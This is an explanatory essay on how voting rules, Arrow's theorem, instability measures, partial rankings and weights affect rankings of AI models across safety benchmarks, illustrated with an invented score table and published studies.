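Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and the one that scores higher on more benchmarks wins. In an example with eight benchmarks, model A beats model B by 7 to 1, and model C ties 4 to 4 with both. These results don't form a consistent ranking, because if A ties with C and C ties with B, then A should tie with B. *What are the best systems?* constructs a similar example with six tasks.

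Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three benchmarks rank models X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X beats Y on two of the three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so every model loses to another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and a model that beats every rival in pairwise comparisons is called a Condorcet winner. The invented table has no Condorcet winner, because A only ties with C.

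Copeland's rule turns majorities into a ranking by scoring each model as the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. A scores 1, C scores 0 and B scores −1. The rule ignores the margin of each victory, so A would get the same credit for beating B by 5 benchmarks to 3.

### Borda count and mean win rate

The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each benchmark. With three models, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

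| Benchmarks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections | 3 × 1 | 3 × 0 | 3 × 2 |
| Biological misuse | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The other four | 4 × 2 | 4 × 1 | 4 × 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **5** | **8** |

Many leaderboards use the same rule under another name. Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the benchmarks. Each model here faces two rivals on eight benchmarks, so A's mean win rate is 11/16, or 69%, compared with 50% for C and 31% for B. Average rank also gives the same order. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, proves that

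W = 1 − (R − 1) / (M − 1),

where W is a model's mean win rate, R is its average rank and M is the number of models. A's average rank is 1.625, which again gives 69%. The formula holds even when models tie, provided that a tie counts as half a win.

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, chose mean win rate for their leaderboard of general abilities because the tasks used different metrics, and they thought averaging these was dubious. They acknowledged that nobody can interpret a mean win rate on its own, since it depends on all the models in the comparison.

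Borda points don't reflect the size of a lead, and they can also overrule a majority. Suppose three benchmarks rank the models XYZ and two rank them YZX. X comes first on most of the benchmarks and beats each rival by 3 to 2, but Y gets 7 points and X only 6, because the other two benchmarks rank X last.

The choice between Borda and Copeland can change the winner on real data. When *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied both to results from HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests, Borda ranked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 first. Copeland's winner was code-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, which was not in Borda's top ten.

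### Kemeny consensus

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking of models that differs least from the benchmarks' rankings. To find it, an evaluator compares every possible ranking with each benchmark's ranking, counts the pairs of models that the two put in opposite order, and chooses the ranking with the lowest total across all benchmarks.

In the invented table, putting A above B contradicts one benchmark, while putting B above A contradicts seven. Each of the other two pairs contradicts four benchmarks in either order. The rankings ABC, ACB and CAB therefore each have 9 disagreements, and the other three each have 15. The rule places A above B but does not determine where C goes.

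*What are the best systems?* treats the Kemeny consensus as the ideal because it always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. The Kemeny consensus is also the only rule that combines this property with two other natural ones. One is consistency, which means that if two groups of benchmarks each rank one model above another, the combined ranking does too.

Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of models grows. Three models have only six possible rankings, but 20 have more than two quintillion. *What are the best systems?* therefore uses Borda as an approximation, which guarantees a ranking with at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. A ranking can meet this loose guarantee and still put the wrong model first.

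### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model is a statistical description of how rankings arise. It gives each model a positive strength, γ. On each benchmark, the chance that a model takes first place is its strength divided by the total strength of all the models. The remaining models then compete for second place in the same way, and so on. The probability of the order C, A, B is therefore

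P(C, A, B) = γC / (γA + γB + γC) × γA / (γA + γB).

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable. For the invented table, the strengths are 0.53 for A, 0.24 for C and 0.23 for B, scaled to add up to 1.

These strengths describe the models badly. They imply that C would come first on 24% of benchmarks and B on 23%, but C came first on half of them and B on none. The formula uses the same strengths for every benchmark, so it can't represent a model that is best at refusing and worst at everything else. It works better when the benchmarks all measure one trait, but safety benchmarks often measure several.

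Ghosh and colleagues applied Plackett–Luce to individual test items instead of whole benchmarks. They compared its rankings and Borda's with rankings by mean score, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. Plackett–Luce scored 0.88 and Borda 0.81 on HELM. On LMMs-Eval, a collection of tests for models that handle images, they scored 0.64 and 0.08. Because the comparison treats the ranking by mean score as correct, it shows that Plackett–Luce reproduces averages better than Borda does, but not that it identifies better models. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that the fitted ranking can contradict pairwise majorities even when those majorities form a consistent order.

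### How a last-placed model reverses the top two

Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth invented model, D. Its scores, in the order of the original columns, are 99, 98, 95, 97, 70, 72, 71 and 68. D does worse than C on every benchmark and has the lowest mean of the four, 83.75. With four models, first place is worth three points, second place two and third place one.

| Benchmarks | Order | A | B | C | D |
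|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections | C, D, A, B | 3 × 1 | 3 × 0 | 3 × 3 | 3 × 2 |
| Biological misuse | C, D, B, A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The other four | A, B, C, D | 4 × 3 | 4 × 2 | 4 × 1 | 4 × 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **9** | **16** | **8** |

Adding D, which finishes last, moves C from trailing A by 8 points to 11 to leading by 16 to 15. C gains eight points because it beats D on all eight benchmarks, while A gains only four because it beats D on four. C's developer could exploit this by entering a weaker version of C that has the same strengths but worse weaknesses.

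Borda fails independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the order of two models to depend only on how each benchmark orders those two. Copeland's rule fails it too, since adding D turns A's lead over C into a tie. Pairwise majority satisfies IIA, so A and C remain tied at 4 to 4, but it can produce circles. Arrow's theorem shows that no ordinal rule can avoid every defect of this kind.

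Ghosh and colleagues list IIA among the properties of Plackett–Luce, but adding D reverses that ranking as well. The fitted strengths become 0.37 for C, 0.31 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.14 for D. If the strengths were already known, the relative chances of A and C wouldn't depend on D. But the program has to estimate them from the rankings, and D's results change the estimates.

The mean of the original percentages avoids this problem because D's scores don't affect any other model's average. HELM's developers switched to mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and can be affected by small changes in scores.

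### What changed when researchers re-ranked benchmarks

*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) was an early application of voting rules to AI leaderboards. It offers eight rules and uses them to re-rank the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests that had ranked systems by their mean score. Both leaderboards include a human baseline, the score of people who took the same tests.

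On GLUE, humans ranked 15th by mean score but second under both the plurality rule, which counts only first places, and the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Humans had the best results on several tasks, and these rules reward first places heavily. On SuperGLUE, humans came first under plurality, Dowdall and Copeland. Researchers had been discussing whether AI systems had exhausted these benchmarks by overtaking people, and the answer depended partly on the aggregation rule.

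Borda changed the ranking much less. Its top seven systems on GLUE were the same as the mean's, with the first four in almost the same order. So an evaluator who hears that "voting" changed a leaderboard needs to know which rule was used.

Rofin and colleagues also measured how often adding a system changed the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and repeated this 50 times. While they built up the 30-system GLUE leaderboard, new entries changed the Borda ranking about eight times on average and the Copeland ranking about three times, but never changed the ranking by mean. Copeland was more stable than Borda but produced more ties, with six on GLUE compared with none for Borda. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody knows the correct ranking, so these results can show that the rules differ but not which is right.

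### How ranks hide the size of a failure

A's score on biological misuse could fall from 60 to 0, or rise to 90, without changing the result under any of these rules, because A would still rank below B. As with the IQM, the developer gets no credit under these rules for such an improvement.

The threshold rule, one of the eight that Rofin and colleagues offer, is designed to penalise bad results by favouring the model with the fewest last places. A comes last once, B three times and C four times, so A wins, even though its only last place is the most serious failure in the table. The rule counts that failure the same as B's last place on plain harmful requests, 97% of which B refused.

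Ranks ignore the size of differences between scores. A's one-point lead over B on plain harmful requests could easily be chance, but it counts as much as B's 31-point lead on biological misuse.

In a political election, it makes sense to ignore how strongly people feel, because nobody can measure one voter's strength of feeling against another's and voters could exaggerate theirs to gain influence. A benchmark, however, records how far apart the models are. Discarding those distances may be reasonable if the units are hard to compare, as with a running time and a refusal rate. But all eight columns of the invented table are pass rates, so discarding the distances there means ignoring the best evidence against A. The test for second-order dominance showed that any risk-averse evaluator who weighs the eight scores equally should put A last, yet A beats B under every voting rule here.

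This insensitivity to size does protect against faulty data. *What are the best systems?* simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and replaced the results on some tasks with scores that reversed the true order. Corrupting between two and five tasks was enough to push the error of the ranking by mean above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying Borda first to the items within each task and then to the tasks kept the error below that level until 10 or 11 tasks were corrupt. Ordinal rules are most dangerous when extreme scores are real, so they are most useful to an evaluator who suspects that those scores are errors.

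### Training on the test

Training a model on a benchmark's own questions can improve its rank without making it generally better. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained small models this way to test how far they could exploit HELM's leaderboard. It concluded that high scores on public benchmarks often reflect memorised test items.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on benchmarks to bribing voters. The developer spends resources on each benchmark it trains on, and this moves its model up that benchmark's ranking while the other models keep their order. The developer wants to reach the top of the leaderboard by training on as few benchmarks as possible. This matches a problem election researchers call shift bribery.

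Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest set of benchmarks is NP-hard under Borda and, when there are no ties, under mean win rate. The best way to cheat on a large leaderboard can therefore be very hard to calculate, but this offers limited protection. When every task costs the same, a fast method can find a set with at most one and a half times the smallest possible number of tasks, plus one. Standard software can find the exact answer for leaderboards of ordinary size.

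They calculated that answer for every model on two sets of capability tests. BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning, had results for 4,507 models on 24 tasks. MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, had results for 22 models on 57 subjects.

| Aggregation rule | Median tasks needed, BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) | Median subjects needed, MMLU (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Mean | 13 | 16 |
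| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

An invented example shows why mean win rate is harder to manipulate than mean score. Suppose the leading model averages 70% on 24 tasks and beats 95% of its rivals, while the cheating developer's model averages 45% and beats half of its rivals. Training on a task raises the cheating model's score there to 100%, a gain of about 55 points, so training on 11 tasks is enough to close the 25-point gap in mean score. The same training raises its win rate on a task by about 50 points, so closing the 45-point gap in mean win rate takes 22 tasks. Win rate takes more tasks because a perfect win rate is only 5 points above the leader's average, while a perfect score is 30 points above it.

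The medians describe a typical model, which starts far from the top. Strong models are a more realistic threat, and for them the advantage of mean win rate is smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place under mean win rate by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.98% under the mean and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

The invented table shows the same pattern. If B's developer trained it to score 100 on truthful answers, its mean would rise to 92.5, above C's. Under Borda, B would need perfect scores on at least three benchmarks to rank first without a tie.

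The calculations assume that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never affects the others. Gordienko and colleagues chose these assumptions to favour the cheating developer, and note that training on leaked questions can make a model worse at other tasks. Among safety benchmarks, models that refuse more on HarmBench also tend to refuse more on SORRY-Bench, so training on one could raise the score on the other without any training on it. But it could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, which would lower its score on over-refusal benchmarks. The numbers for capability tests therefore don't show how many safety benchmarks a developer would have to train on.

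## Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Pairwise majority gives an inconsistent result on the invented table, and adding the last-placed model D reverses the top two under Borda. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every ordinal rule has some flaw of this kind. He was thinking of citizens who rank policies or candidates, but his proof applies equally to benchmarks that rank AI models. He set five modest-looking conditions that a good rule should meet and showed that no ordinal rule for three or more models can meet them all.

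### The five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the conditions in their modern form.

Unrestricted domain means that the rule must work for any pattern of rankings. Three models can be ranked in six orders without ties, so eight benchmarks can produce 6⁸ patterns, or about 1.7 million. In some of them, the over-refusal benchmarks exactly reverse the order on the refusal benchmarks. Arrow included this condition because people often have to choose a procedure before they know which preferences it will combine, as the organisers of a public leaderboard do. An evaluator who already has the scores can choose a rule after seeing them, but that choice can effectively decide which model wins.

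Social ordering requires the output to be a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X has to rank at least as high as Z. Pairwise majority can fail this condition by producing a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A buyer's choice then depends on the order of the comparisons. If the buyer compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, Z wins. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with Z and X leads to Y.

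The Pareto condition requires the combined ranking to place one model above another whenever every benchmark does. Model C scores higher than D on all eight benchmarks, so a rule that ranked D above C would violate the condition.

Non-dictatorship means that no single benchmark determines the ranking regardless of the others. Suppose an evaluator ranks models by their results on a biological misuse benchmark and uses the other benchmarks, in a fixed order, only to break ties. The biological misuse benchmark is then a dictator in Arrow's sense. This rule meets the other four conditions, and someone who fears biological misuse far more than anything else might want it. But a lead of one item on that benchmark would outweigh any losses on the other seven.

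The fifth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that the order of any two models not depend on other models' results. Borda failed it when D joined the table, but it can also fail when no model is added or removed. With D in the table, C leads A by 16 points to 15. If D's scores on truthful answers and sycophancy rose to 87, D would overtake C on both benchmarks. C would lose two points and A would lead by 15 to 14, although every benchmark would still rank A and C in the same order as before.

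IIA is the most disputed of the five conditions. A defender of Borda can argue that the other models provide useful information. If 20 models finish between A and B on a benchmark, the gap between A and B is probably larger than if none do. That is a good argument when only rankings are available, but a safety evaluator usually has the scores and can see the gap directly.

### A proof in four steps

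*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) starts with a rule that meets every condition except non-dictatorship and shows that one voter must be a dictator. In the version below, the voters are benchmarks and X, Y and Z are any three models.

1. If every benchmark puts Y either first or last, the combined ranking must also put Y first or last. Suppose instead that Y ended up in the middle, with X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z. Now change the benchmarks' rankings so that Z is above X on all of them, leaving Y where it is. Because Y is at the top or bottom of each ranking, this doesn't change how any benchmark orders X and Y, or Y and Z. By IIA, the combined ranking still has X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, so X is at least as high as Z. But every benchmark now puts Z above X, so the Pareto condition requires Z to be above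 X. This is a contradiction.

2. Start with Y last on every benchmark, which puts it last in the combined ranking. Then move Y from last to first on one benchmark at a time. Once Y is first on all of them, it must be first in the combined ranking. By step 1, it can never be in between, so it must jump from last to first when it moves on one particular benchmark. Call this the pivotal benchmark.

3. The pivotal benchmark decides the order of X and Z. To see this, take the arrangement in the last row of the table, where the other benchmarks can order X and Z in any way.

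| | Benchmarks before the pivotal one | Pivotal benchmark | Benchmarks after it | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the jump | Y first | Y last | Y last | Y last |
| Just after the jump | Y first | Y first | Y last | Y first |
| Test arrangement | Y first | X, then Y, then Z | Y last | X, then Y, then Z |

In the test arrangement, every benchmark orders X and Y as it did just before the jump, when Y was last, so X must be above Y. Every benchmark orders Y and Z as it did just after the jump, when Y was first, so Y must be above Z. Therefore X is above Z, even if every other benchmark puts Z above X. By IIA, this doesn't depend on where Y is.

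4. The same benchmark also decides the order of X and Y. Repeating the argument with Z as the moving model shows that some benchmark decides that order. It can't be a different benchmark, because the combined order of X and Y changed at the jump, when only the pivotal benchmark's ranking had changed. The same reasoning applies to Y and Z, so the pivotal benchmark decides every pair and is a dictator.

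The University of Pennsylvania's *Notes on Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* work through this proof with five alternatives and six voters and write out each ranking.

### What the theorem covers

Arrow's theorem applies to ordinal rules that combine at least two benchmarks into a ranking of at least three models. With only two models, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions, because majority results can form a cycle only among three or more models.

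Arrow's theorem applies only to ordinal rules that produce a ranking. It doesn't cover the mean, which uses the size of the scores, or a pass-or-fail verdict on one model. If a company rejects any model that scores below 80 on biological misuse, it will reject A whether or not C and D are in the table.

Arrow's theorem shows that each rule fails for some pattern of rankings, but it doesn't show how often, and the pattern might never occur in practice.

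An evaluator could relax the demand for consistency, requiring it only when one model beats another and not when two tie. Pairwise majority would meet this weaker demand in the invented table, where its only inconsistency involves ties. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any rule meeting the weaker demand and Arrow's other conditions gives each benchmark in some group a veto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The rule ranks one model above another whenever every benchmark in the group does, and never when any of them ranks the two the other way. If the group has only one member, that benchmark is a dictator.

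### How unstable real leaderboards are

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how easily the rankings on existing leaderboards change, and whether this depends on how differently each leaderboard's tasks rank the models. Each leaderboard combines several tasks, which correspond to the eight benchmarks in the invented table.

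Their measure of disagreement, which they call diversity, is

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. To find S, an evaluator adds up each model's ranks across the tasks, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

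In the invented table, the rank totals are 13 for A, 19 for B and 16 for C, so S is 9 + 9 + 0 = 18 and diversity is 0.86. That is very high, though three models are too few for a reliable estimate. Diversity is also 1 if half the tasks rank the models in one order and the other half in the reverse order, so the measure can't distinguish this split from random disagreement.

Their other measure, sensitivity, is how much the final ranking could change while every task still orders the ranked models the same way. For ordinal leaderboards, which ranked models by mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt started with the top 20% of models and searched the remaining 80% for the models whose addition would most change the order of that top 20%.

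Adding a model can't change the order of the others when they are ranked by mean score, so for cardinal leaderboards they considered replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. This moves every model's score towards the result of guessing, which shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order on that task.

In the invented table, if random verdicts replaced the real ones on half the biological misuse items, the expected scores would move halfway to 50%, to 55 for A, 70.5 for B and 74 for C. The overall means would then be 89.4 for A, 88.8 for C and 88.4 for B. A would move from last to first, even though each of the eight benchmarks would still rank the three models in the same order as before.

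Zhang and Hardt applied these measures to seven cardinal and eleven ordinal leaderboards. The cardinal ones mostly tested language models, and seven of the ordinal ones tested image generators. The table gives their results for three of the cardinal leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Diversity | Share of pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
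| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the ranking was. For cardinal leaderboards, disagreement correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move. For ordinal leaderboards, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores, which they had to estimate, may have weakened the ordinal results. On more than half of the ordinal leaderboards, adding models could move one of the top models at least half the maximum distance.

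They also built two artificial benchmarks as extremes. One copied a single task 100 times, which made the ranking perfectly stable but no more informative than one task. The other gave every model random scores on every task. The real leaderboards fell roughly along a straight line between the two, so none combined varied tasks with a stable ranking.

These are worst cases, because the search was for the most disruptive change. In the cardinal test, as few as 1% of a task's items had to keep their correct answers, so a change could nearly remove the task from the average. It's debatable whether such a change is irrelevant, since shrinking the gaps on one task has the same effect as giving it less weight. But OpenLLM was unstable even when at least half the items on each task kept their answers. Under that limit, 13% of pairs could change order and one model could move 45% of the maximum distance.

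### Why scores help only if their units are comparable

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains that attaching numbers to preferences isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem, which still holds if one person's numbers can't be compared with another's.

To see why, suppose that each benchmark has its own arbitrary unit and zero point. Multiplying one benchmark's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them should then leave a rule's ranking unchanged. On plain harmful requests, A leads B by 98 to 97. Multiplying both scores by 31 and subtracting 2,940 gives 98 and 67, which increases the lead from 1 point to 31. Rescaling can turn a lead of any size into a lead of any other size, but it never changes which score is higher. Under IIA, the rule can use only the scores of the two models it is comparing, so it can depend only on which model scores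 higher on each benchmark, which makes it ordinal.

Arrow left out comparisons between people because he thought it made no sense to add one person's feelings to another's. That objection is weaker for benchmarks, because their scores count outcomes such as a recipe for a poison or a refused medical question, and people can at least argue about how bad each outcome is.

Sen points out that even limited comparisons across benchmarks remove the impossibility. An evaluator may be able to compare levels, for instance judging that 60% on biological misuse is worse than 80% on harmless requests, without knowing what a percentage point is worth on either benchmark. Ranking models by their lowest score then meets all of Arrow's conditions. Taking a mean requires the stronger assumption that the value of a point on each benchmark is known.

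Rough values can be enough for a definite ranking. In Sen's example, nobody can measure happiness precisely, but Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome was clearly smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans. In the invented table, suppose that a point is worth the same on each of the seven benchmarks other than biological misuse. Weighted totals then rank the models C, B, A whenever a point on biological misuse is worth more than 0.74 of a point on the others. An evaluator who is sure that it's worth at least as much as a point on the others doesn't need an exact figure.

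The comparison has to come from outside the table, though, which rules out min–max rescaling, because its units depend on the models tested.

### When majority rule works

Another way around the theorem is to drop the requirement that a rule work for every possible pattern of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined which patterns real benchmarks produce. They mainly used HELM's results for older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They treated each subject as a separate election in which the voters were measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length.

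They found a circle in the results for formal logic:

| Measure | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Time in seconds (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Length in bytes (lower is better) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

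They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one choice of added model reversed the order of two or more of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15.

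The figure of 51 subjects overstates how common circles are, because a subject counted if even one of its many combinations produced a circle. In a separate test, Gordienko and colleagues chose 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six measures, which gave 198,702 elections across all the subjects. Pairwise majority produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

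They tested for three patterns that guarantee consistency. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. In the subject of human ageing, for example, three models fit this pattern:

| Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5 |
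| Time | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-0613, GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106 |

A different model comes first on each measure, but GPT-4-0613 is between the other two on the line and never comes last. It beats each of them on two of the three measures.

Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models contains a smaller group that each measure puts either entirely above or entirely below the rest. One measure may put the group above the rest while another puts it below. Rankings are distance-restricted if no two measures disagree about the order of more than one pair of models, in the strict form that Gordienko and colleagues tested.

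With any of these patterns, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and satisfies the Pareto condition, non-dictatorship and IIA. For single-peaked and group-separable rankings, this is guaranteed only if the number of measures is odd and no measure has ties.

Each pairing of a set of models with a set of measures was one setting, for 3,486 in total. The table shows how many settings had each pattern in all 57 subjects.

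| Measures in the setting | Settings | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Distance-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measures only | 415 | 411 (99.0%) | 365 (88.0%) | 329 (79.3%) |
| At least one of time and length | 3,071 | 1,015 (33.1%) | 843 (27.5%) | 132 (4.3%) |
| All settings | 3,486 | 1,426 (40.9%) | 1,208 (34.7%) | 461 (13.2%) |

At least one pattern held throughout in 1,620 settings, or 46.5%. But four of the six measures were slightly different checks of whether an answer was correct, so their rankings were bound to agree. With two accuracy measures and one measure of time or length, majority rule was consistent in 99.94% of elections, largely because the two similar measures could outvote the third. With one measure each of accuracy, time and length, it was consistent in 80.84%.

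Majority rule also produced more circles when more models were compared. With three measures, it was consistent in 98.3% of elections between three models and 80.0% of those between nine. When Gordienko and colleagues broke ties at random instead of alphabetically, the share of settings that were single-peaked in every subject fell from 40.9% to about 30%.

They repeated the analysis on two collections of results for simpler machine learning programs.

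| Collection | Measures | Datasets | At least one pattern | Consistent majority ranking | One program beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time and test time | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

The patterns guarantee a consistent ranking but aren't necessary for one, so Gordienko and colleagues advise evaluators who don't find them to check the majority results directly. If there is no consistent ranking, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, the shortlist left out at least one program for 18 of the 19 datasets without an overall winner.

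A consistent ranking can still depend on the choice of questions. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions, the original winner beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

Getting one ranking for all 57 subjects takes a further step. Gordienko and colleagues propose choosing a ranking that is central among the subjects' rankings, much as a median is central among numbers. But this is another ordinal rule, so Arrow's theorem applies again unless the subjects' rankings also follow a suitable pattern.

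### Whether the results carry over to safety benchmarks

The two papers seem to disagree about how much an evaluator should worry, but they studied different rules and different failures.

| | Zhang and Hardt | Gordienko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they combined | Results from different tasks | Different measures of the same task |
| Rules tested for most of the results | Mean score and mean win rate | Pairwise majority |
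| Main failure studied | Models change order after an irrelevant change | Majorities form a circle |
| Conclusion | More disagreement makes a ranking less stable | Some kinds of disagreement still allow a consistent ranking |

Pairwise majority always satisfies IIA, so adding a model can't cause the reversals that Zhang and Hardt found with mean win rate. Both papers found fewer problems when the rankings agreed more closely. However, Gordienko and colleagues found 760 elections in which accuracy, time and length each had a different winner. A third of these still followed one of the three patterns, so the kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount.

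This distinction matters for safety benchmarks because refusal and over-refusal benchmarks tend to rank models in opposite orders. Suppose refusal benchmarks ranked models from strictest to most lenient and over-refusal benchmarks ranked them in exactly the reverse order. With equal numbers of each, diversity would be 1, the same as for random rankings. But the rankings would be single-peaked, since all the models would lie on a line from strict to lenient. With an odd number of benchmarks, majority rule would give a consistent ranking, but it would be the order on whichever type was more numerous, so adding two more refusal benchmarks could reverse the whole ranking.

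Real safety benchmarks are less orderly. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, refusal and over-refusal were not perfectly opposed, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Unrelated rankings quickly become less likely to be single-peaked as the number of models grows. Gordienko and colleagues calculated that three random rankings have a 78% chance of being single-peaked with three models, 2.4% with six and less than 0.01% with nine.

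Neither paper tested a set of benchmarks that included both refusal and over-refusal. Zhang and Hardt's closest case was a leaderboard of 20 tasks concerning nudity in generated images. The closest parallel in *Beyond Arrow* is OpenML, where accuracy conflicts with speed and half the datasets had no consistent majority ranking. This suggests that some safety results will also lack a consistent majority ranking, but it can't be used to estimate how many. Evaluators can check their own results with just a score matrix.

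The rankings in the invented table are group-separable, one of the three patterns, because Model C comes either first or last on every benchmark. Majority rule still fails because the number of benchmarks is even, which lets C tie 4 to 4 with both A and B. Removing any one benchmark gives a consistent ranking, but that ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of which benchmark to remove. Removing plain harmful requests gives the order A, B, C, while removing truthful answers gives C, A, B.

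### Leaving some models unranked

An evaluator can also drop the requirement that every pair of models be ranked. The result is a partial ranking, which puts one model above another only when there is no conflicting evidence.

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) used this approach to compare three methods of training neural networks on eight problems. It ranked one method above another on a problem only if it was better in speed or final performance and no worse in the other. If one method was faster and the other performed better, the pair was left unordered.

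This gave them eight partial rankings. They calculated how typical each was of the whole set, rather than merging them into one. The scores ranged from 0.65 for the most typical down to 0.29. The lowest-scoring ranking came from a program that learned to predict the text of *War and Peace*, on which the most basic training method did better than two that were meant to improve on it. A safety evaluator could use the same approach to find out whether models rank differently in one setting, such as coding or health advice, than in the others.

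A partial ranking may not answer the most important question, however. If the evaluator requires all eight benchmarks in the invented table to agree, no two of A, B and C can be ranked. Adding D creates three more pairs, but only C and D can be ranked. Averaging related benchmarks first doesn't help, because the average of the four that reward refusing and resisting puts the original three in the order C, B, A, and the average of the other four puts them in the order A, B, C.

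Adding benchmarks makes this worse, because a new result can remove the order between two models but can't restore it. Chance can also remove an order. Suppose one model really is safer on all eight benchmarks, but each benchmark independently has a 10% chance of showing the opposite. All eight will then agree only 43% of the time.

Partial rankings also can't rule out extreme models. No model that answers even one harmful request can rank above a program that refuses everything, however useless the program is. An evaluator who wants to rule that program out has to decide how many refused harmless requests outweigh one answered harmful request.

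## Weights, duplicate benchmarks and missing results

Weights are the usual way to state how many refused harmless requests outweigh one answered harmful request. A weighted mean multiplies each of a model's n scores by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The ratio between two weights is an exchange rate. If biological misuse has a weight of 20% and sycophancy has 5%, a model can make up for losing one point on biological misuse by gaining four on sycophancy. In an ordinary mean, every weight is 1/n and every exchange rate is one to one.

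### Equal weights are a choice

Most composites use equal weights. One argument for them is that unequal weights let the designer's opinions affect the result. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance*, which measures countries against United Nations goals, gives this reason for weighting its 166 indicators equally. But 57 of those indicators concern the environment, so the environment gets 34% of the total weight. According to the OECD, equal weights can also hide a lack of evidence about how much each part matters.

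An evaluator also has to decide whether to weight benchmarks or subjects equally. The eight benchmarks in the invented table could form four subjects: harmful requests (plain requests, jailbreaks and biological misuse), agents (prompt injections and cheating), honesty (truthful answers and sycophancy) and over-refusal. Averaging within each subject and then across the four reverses the whole ranking.

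| What gets equal weight | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.75 | C, B, A |
| Four subjects | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.4 | A, B, C |

The weight on harmless requests answered doubles from 12.5% to 25%, which hurts C, and the weight on biological misuse falls from 12.5% to 8.3%, which helps A.

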